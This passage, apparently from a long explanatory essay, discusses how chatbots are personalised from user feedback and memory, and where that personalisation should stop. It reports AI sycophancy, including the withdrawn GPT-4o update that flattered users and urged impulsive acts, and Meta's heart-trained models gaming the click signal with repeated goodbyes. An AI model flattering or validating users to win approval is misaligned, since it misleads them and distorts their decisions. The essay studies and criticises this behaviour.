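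LINEUP deals with the cold start by predicting a person's eight numbers from their history and then adjusting them. Sui and colleagues report that it still outperformed the methods it was compared with when history was limited. Someone with no history still needs a default.

### Who gives feedback, and what a click means

Satisfied users often leave without saying so. In the conversations studied for *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback. Follow-up messages supply more evidence than rating buttons do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that a program for detecting sentiment in developers' messages covered far more of their conversations than thumbs ratings did. But strongly negative messages (0.2%) were about seven times as common as strongly positive ones (0.03%). *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also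 found little positive feedback in public chat records, and describes the positive feedback it did find as a noisy training signal.

Users who rate responses may differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Claude, warns that users choose whether to rate and may mostly rate unusually good or bad conversations. Differences in how often people rate can also distort the result. If 10% of users like effusive answers and rate ten times as often as other users, they supply 53% of the ratings.

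A click may not mean approval of the answer either. People often gave Meta AI a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chat model with different weights on the heart reward, and tested each on at least a million live prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
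|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The third version sometimes produced repeated goodbyes when a user's message was unclear. Responses from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions as the original's. The 28% increase was only 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

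The heart reward model was accurate in one sense. Its average scores for ten earlier chat models had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts those models received. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. It predicted clicks well, and clicks were a poor measure of helpfulness. (A reward based on thumbs ratings also contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.)

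Other records of behaviour have the same problem. Gemini may treat a purchase as a sign of approval and recommend the sequel to a book the user returned.

### Tastes that change, and accounts that people share

A user's profile can become outdated. Venkatachary gives the example of Gemini suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. ChatGPT has a background process that is meant to prevent such mistakes by rewriting old entries. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to say that the trip is over.

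With ratings, a developer can give less weight to old evidence:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

With a half-life of 90 days, a year-old rating has 6% of the weight of a new one. But discounting old ratings makes the shortage of feedback worse. If Elena leaves one rating every 50 days, her ratings together never count for more than about three new ones, however long she uses the product. A longer half-life would keep more evidence, but the model would adapt more slowly when her tastes change.

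Preferences also depend on the task. Sui and colleagues measured how useful each shared adjustment was for different requests. Differences between the same person's requests accounted for 83% of the variation in usefulness when tagging films and 61% when categorising news. A fixed profile can't capture these differences. Venkatachary gives the example of Gemini planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee. Claude's separate memory for each project may help, since it keeps preferences with the work they apply to.

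Sharing an account creates a similar problem. If Elena likes short answers and her partner likes long ones, their combined ratings look like one person's inconsistent ratings. A reward model fitted to them may favour a medium length that suits neither. Gemini's designers report a related mistake, in which the model attributes a family member's interests to the user because the household shares a YouTube account. Separate accounts solve this if people use them. Temporary chats, which don't add to memory, can also keep a one-off request for someone else out of the profile.

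### Manipulated feedback

Some users try to change a model's behaviour by giving feedback that doesn't reflect what they think of the answer. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial". False ratings in a personal profile mostly affect the person who gave them, but in a shared reward model they can affect everyone.

Sparse feedback increases the risk, as does relying on a few raters. Han and colleagues also raised the share of examples with hearts from about 0.1% of real messages to 10% of their training data, so each heart, honest or not, counted roughly a hundred times as much relative to an unmarked response. They left adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward model to limit the damage, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

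A developer can limit how much any one account contributes, as LoRe does, but this doesn't help if one person controls many accounts. Removing unusual ratings is riskier for a pluralistic reward model, because a minority with a sincere but uncommon preference can look much like an organised campaign. Comparing suspicious ratings with those of known, paid raters from the same group is slower, but less likely to discard the minority's ratings.

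### What a preference profile reveals

A profile good enough to personalise replies will often contain things a person would tell few others. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people, who requested their data under European law and donated it. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed some requests, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.6%, among 7,051 memory updates.

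About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failing at major career decisions. The 7% that fell into the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health, may overlap with the 28%. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such details unless the user asked.

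These percentages are rough because GPT-4o sorted the memories, and its labels matched the researchers' on 74% of a sample of 100. The 28% is probably too low as a legal estimate, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which could include nearly everything stored under someone's account. The study also examined ChatGPT's older system of saved memories, and the newer one depends even less on explicit requests.

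Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics to memory unless the user turns this on. It never saves some details, including government ID numbers and immigration status. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete memories made from it.

Privacy also depends on what the company uses for training. Google trains Gemini on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce those responses. It doesn't train directly on people's inboxes or photo libraries, but some of an email's content could still reach the training data this way. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that at least two providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a user's decision to opt out of training, without warning the user.

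Storing a user's preferences as a few numbers reveals less at a glance than a written profile, but the numbers aren't anonymous. Eight 16-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so each user's set is likely to be unique. Anyone with access to the shared model could also use a user's numbers to test which responses it scores highly, and learn, for instance, that the user prefers religious replies about grief.

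### Training on feedback without collecting it

Federated training keeps each person's feedback on their own device. It repeats four steps:

1. The server sends the current reward model to a sample of devices.
2. Each device works out how its user's choices would change the model.
3. The device sends back the proposed change but not the choices.
4. The server averages the changes and updates the model.

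With a low-rank reward model, each device could also keep its user's personal weights and send back only changes to the shared functions. But the device must be able to run the reward model, so people with older phones may have less influence on it. Averaging these changes across users also works less well when their preferences would change the model in very different ways.

A proposed change can still reveal something about the choices behind it. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. It guarantees that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. (Many practical versions also allow a tiny chance of exceeding this limit.)

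The noise distorts results most for small groups. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of each group prefers answer A on each of 50 questions, with a total ε of 1 for each person's answers. The simplest method gives each question an equal ε of 0.02 and adds noise to each count with a standard deviation of √2 / 0.02, or about 71 people.

| People in the group | Ordinary sampling error | Error from privacy noise |
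|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
| 200 | 3.5 percentage points | 35 percentage points |

A group 50 times smaller has about seven times the sampling error but 50 times the error from privacy noise. More efficient methods add less noise, but the error from this noise is still inversely proportional to the size of the group. With an error of 35 points, the developer would learn almost nothing about the smaller group.

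Private training adds noise and limits how far one person's data can move the reward model at each step. People whose preferences the model predicts badly tend to produce the largest proposed changes, so the limit reduces their influence most. A pluralistic reward model therefore loses accuracy for the people it most needs to learn about. The developer only needs to add noise when training the shared parts of the model, because nobody else sees personal weights that stay on the user's device.

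OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention federated or differentially private training in their descriptions of their memory features. Federated training would protect users of these products less than it might seem, because cloud-based chatbots already send users' conversations to the company's servers.

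## Where should personalisation stop, and who decides?

A company that personalises a chatbot has to decide which preferences to serve. Elena's wish for short answers harms nobody. But if she wants to hear that her doctor is wrong about her medication, or wants help writing abuse about a neighbour, a reward model fitted to her ratings will score those replies highly too.

### Reasons to personalise and reasons to stop

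In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) set out the arguments for and against personalisation. One argument for it is autonomy. Social media users often feel powerless against the algorithms that choose what they see, and a chatbot that follows its user's wishes gives back some control. Another is usefulness, since a tutor works better if it knows what the pupil has already learned. Personalisation can also stop one culture's norms from becoming everyone's default. For example, WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, gave a mainly Western description when asked what a wedding looks like.

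The arguments for limiting personalisation concern three kinds of harm. A user could harm others by adapting a model to produce misogynistic posts or fraudulent messages in bulk. A model could harm its own users if they rely on it too much or it confirms their mistakes, and they also lose privacy. And if everyone gets a different account of the world, people may lose the shared facts they need to argue with each other. Kirk and colleagues support this concern mostly by analogy with social media and search engines, so it is the most speculative of the three.

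*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposed three tiers of control, and a later version of the work keeps both the proposal and the name.

1. **Law** rules out some content for everyone, such as incitement to genocide or child abuse material.
2. **Each company** adds its own limits. One might allow a model with far-left or far-right views, while another allows only centrist ones.
3. **The user** decides everything that remains, such as how complex the language is or what the model remembers.

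A lower tier can't override a higher one. This makes clear who acts at each level, but the hard cases are all in the second tier, where the framework leaves companies to set the limits on personalisation.

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Kirk and colleagues mention, would let people personalise a chatbot as they like unless they harm others. The principle may not permit even a chatbot that flatters only its own user, because the flattery can affect other people too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 2,405 participants in which even one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more convinced that they were right.

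### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear instead of what is accurate or useful. The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

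The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

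In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. A modest change in the weights can therefore reward flattery without anyone deciding to do so.

Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the updated model felt slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about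 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty can block a launch even when user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early.

GPT‑4o's sycophancy was a failure of shared training, since everyone got the same model. OpenAI observed in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users, which is an argument for more personalisation. But a personal reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could repeat the mistake one user at a time. People who dislike flattery would escape it, but those who enjoy it would get more, because nobody else's ratings would counteract theirs.

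### Do memory and profiles increase sycophancy?

OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Later research has found a more general effect, with exceptions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested models with context from real users' conversations and distinguished between agreeing too readily and adopting the user's viewpoint. Models generally agreed more when they had a profile of the user built from memory. They adopted the user's viewpoint more when the context told them more about that user. But user context didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, and a memory profile didn't increase it in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model writes poor profiles.

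*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that an explicit profile was the strongest influence. Surprisingly, the content of the profile often mattered little. The researchers sorted the affected queries by how many different user profiles led to a sycophantic answer:

| Share of profiles that led to sycophancy | Share of affected queries |
|---|---|
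| At least three-quarters | 57.8% |
| Between these levels | 36.7% |
| A quarter or less | 5.5% |

A user profile of almost any kind seems to make the model more agreeable. If the model were matching its answers to each person's views, most queries should fall in the last row, but they don't. Some of these queries may invite flattery even without a profile, so a comparison needs to include answers given with no information about the user.

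The effect can be hard to spot. Two smaller models still gave sycophantic answers, but a model judge rarely traced them to the profile. A developer who searches for replies like "as a teacher, you're right to think so" would miss most of these cases.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate the possible causes. Models receive a profile that either matches the simulated user or doesn't, and a conversation history that is either personal or purely analytical. If a mismatched profile has the same effect as a matched one, the model is responding to personal detail in general rather than to who the user is.

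### Enjoying one chatbot and learning from another

Personal reward models learn from what people like, so it matters whether people like being flattered. Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One validated the person's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post, reports that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

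The study measured whether people felt they had learned, so it doesn't show that they understood their problem better or made a better decision. It also covered one conversation on one subject. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which is probably the most worrying result for developers.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found something similar. On average, participants rated an objective chatbot 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Their ratings of the ordinary chatbot didn't differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions.

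But people's tastes in sycophancy also differ. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was objective. Since 45.4% chose one of the other two, a personalised model could serve many people better than a flattering default does. Someone would still have to decide how it should treat the majority who chose the sycophantic chatbot.

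The case against simply giving that majority what it chose is that flattery can mislead even a careful thinker. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that someone who updates their beliefs correctly but receives only confirming evidence becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. Suppose a person is 60% sure that a friend has wronged them, and assumes that a chatbot is three times as likely to agree if they are right as if they are wrong. One agreeing reply raises their confidence to 82%, and a second raises it to 93%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, neither reply was evidence that they were right.

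People do act on such advice. Lee also cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI. Of the 449 who had used it for mental health or counselling, 17.8% said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner.

### Building the limits

The simplest limit adds a safety score to the personal reward. Suppose a user is angry with a neighbour, and the model drafts two letters:

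| | Personal reward | Safety score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive letter | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Firm but civil letter | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The civil letter wins. But if another user values the abusive letter at 12, its total rises to 13 and it wins. When scores are summed, a user with strong enough preferences can override the limit, and Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale to prevent this. Meta's experiment with hearts had a separate safety reward model, but safety scores still fell somewhat.

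A fixed rule works differently:

choose the response with the highest r(x, A, u), among those with s(x, A) ≥ τ

Here s is the safety score and τ is a threshold, the same for every user. With τ at 5, the abusive letter is excluded however much someone wants it. This expresses mathematically Kirk and colleagues' rule that a lower tier can't override a higher one.

A fixed rule is only as reliable as the score used to enforce it, and personalisation can make that score's errors more likely to reach the user. Suppose a checker misses 10% of false answers, and a quarter of a model's drafts tell the user something false that they would like to hear. If the model writes one draft, a false answer gets past the checker 2.5% of the time. If it writes 16 drafts, four of them false, at least one false draft gets past 34% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. The personal reward model will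 then tend to pick that draft because the user would like it.

The score may also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's safety tests in April 2025 focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and a model can pass those tests while encouraging an ordinary user to quit their job in a rage. There is also no one obvious place to set the threshold. In the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, panels drawn from some ethnic groups flagged images that a mixed panel would not have flagged.

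Developers can also limit sycophancy by instructing models to avoid it. Lee describes how Georgia Tech researchers Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. Also having the models check their own replies raised the reduction to 77%. No real patients took part, and developers could easily drop the instruction if users complained about it.

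A third approach is to personalise style but not facts. The user can choose the length, tone and vocabulary of an answer about vaccines, while its claims stay the same for everyone. A developer could do this by generating one set of facts and using the personal reward model only to select the wording.

Personalising style but not facts works for some requests but not all. A preference for brevity can remove a warning, and a preference for warmth can turn into agreement. Some of GPT-4o's testers worried about its tone and style, and the finished model also endorsed bad decisions. Many questions also have no factual answer. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, separates accepting a user's false statement from endorsing an exaggerated claim about values. A rule about facts covers the first problem but not the second. The choice between a religious and a secular reply to a grieving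 person is a matter of neither style nor fact, and personalisation has the most to offer in cases like this.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* suggests that in political conversations, a model should recognise the user's views but introduce others where appropriate. That seems right, though someone has to judge which other views are worth mentioning, as with Overton pluralism.

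### Company rules

Companies currently set most of these limits. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

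The word "ordinarily" allows a model to conclude that someone who asks for constant praise would be better served by an honest opinion. It also makes the limit on personalisation depend on the model's judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check than a list of banned content.

People can hold a company to written rules. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and OpenAI still released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it had no launch test for sycophancy. Companies also have a conflict of interest in enforcing such rules. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted and preferred the flattering models that distorted their judgement, so a company that enforces its own rule may lose users to one that doesn't.

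### Asking the public

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public write the rules. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported. The measure they used is roughly

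consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

If 95% of one group and 55% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.52. A statement with 74% support in both scores 0.55, so it ranks higher even though its average support is slightly lower. This scoring protects a minority from rules that only the majority wants.

The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3.

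The method left out a dispute close to the question of where personalisation should stop. The two groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so neither view entered the constitution. A rule that keeps only what everyone accepts will tend to leave out the most disputed limits, and the developer then decides them by default. The organisers also chose the participants, merged similar statements and reworded them for training.

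OpenAI's collective alignment survey, published in August 2025, started from the company's rules instead. More than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible responses to prompts on contested subjects and gave their reasons. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI changed parts of the Spec where they didn't. But it declined to allow political content tailored to particular people, which participants had tended to favour, because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. That may well be the right decision, though it also shows that the survey was advisory and the company kept the final say on a question about personalisation.

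### Deliberation

Votes and surveys record what people think before they have heard the other side. In deliberation, people exchange reasons first and can change their minds. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested a way to deliberate with many people. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted group statements, and a personalised reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule used these predictions to choose a statement, which the language model revised after members criticised it.

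In the study, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and group members' views often moved closer together. Here the personalised reward models helped find common ground instead of giving each person a separate answer.

A company could ask such groups whether a chatbot should flatter its users or tailor its answers to their politics. The experiments were about public policy, though, so they don't show that people would agree about chatbots. Deliberation also takes far more of each person's time than a survey, and whoever organises it still chooses the questions and decides whether to follow the result.

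### Are preferences the right basis?

All these methods begin with what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is a mistake. A choice between two replies doesn't record the values behind it, and people often form their preferences on the spot. A reward model also has to put values on a single scale, which may be impossible for some of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good tutor, for instance, doesn't do a pupil's homework, even if the pupil would rate the result highly.

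The evidence on sycophancy supports much of this. Kirk and colleagues see benefits in personalisation but do not claim that it gives people what they would endorse on reflection.

The reply is that people disagree about what a good tutor or adviser does, and the only way to find out what standards they could accept is to ask them. Their answers are still preferences, but about rules instead of responses. A developer who overrules users for their own good may also only be imposing the developer's taste.

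The objection applies most strongly to thumbs and hearts, which record how someone felt just after reading a reply, and less to preferences that people have had time to consider. A developer could ask users a week later whether some advice had helped, or let them choose in advance how often they want the chatbot to challenge them, and train the personal reward model on those answers. Such feedback would be scarcer than clicks. In Hall and Hart's experiment, which chatbot people favoured depended on whether they were asked what they enjoyed or what they had learned from, so the choice of question can determine which kind of chatbot a reward model learns to reward.
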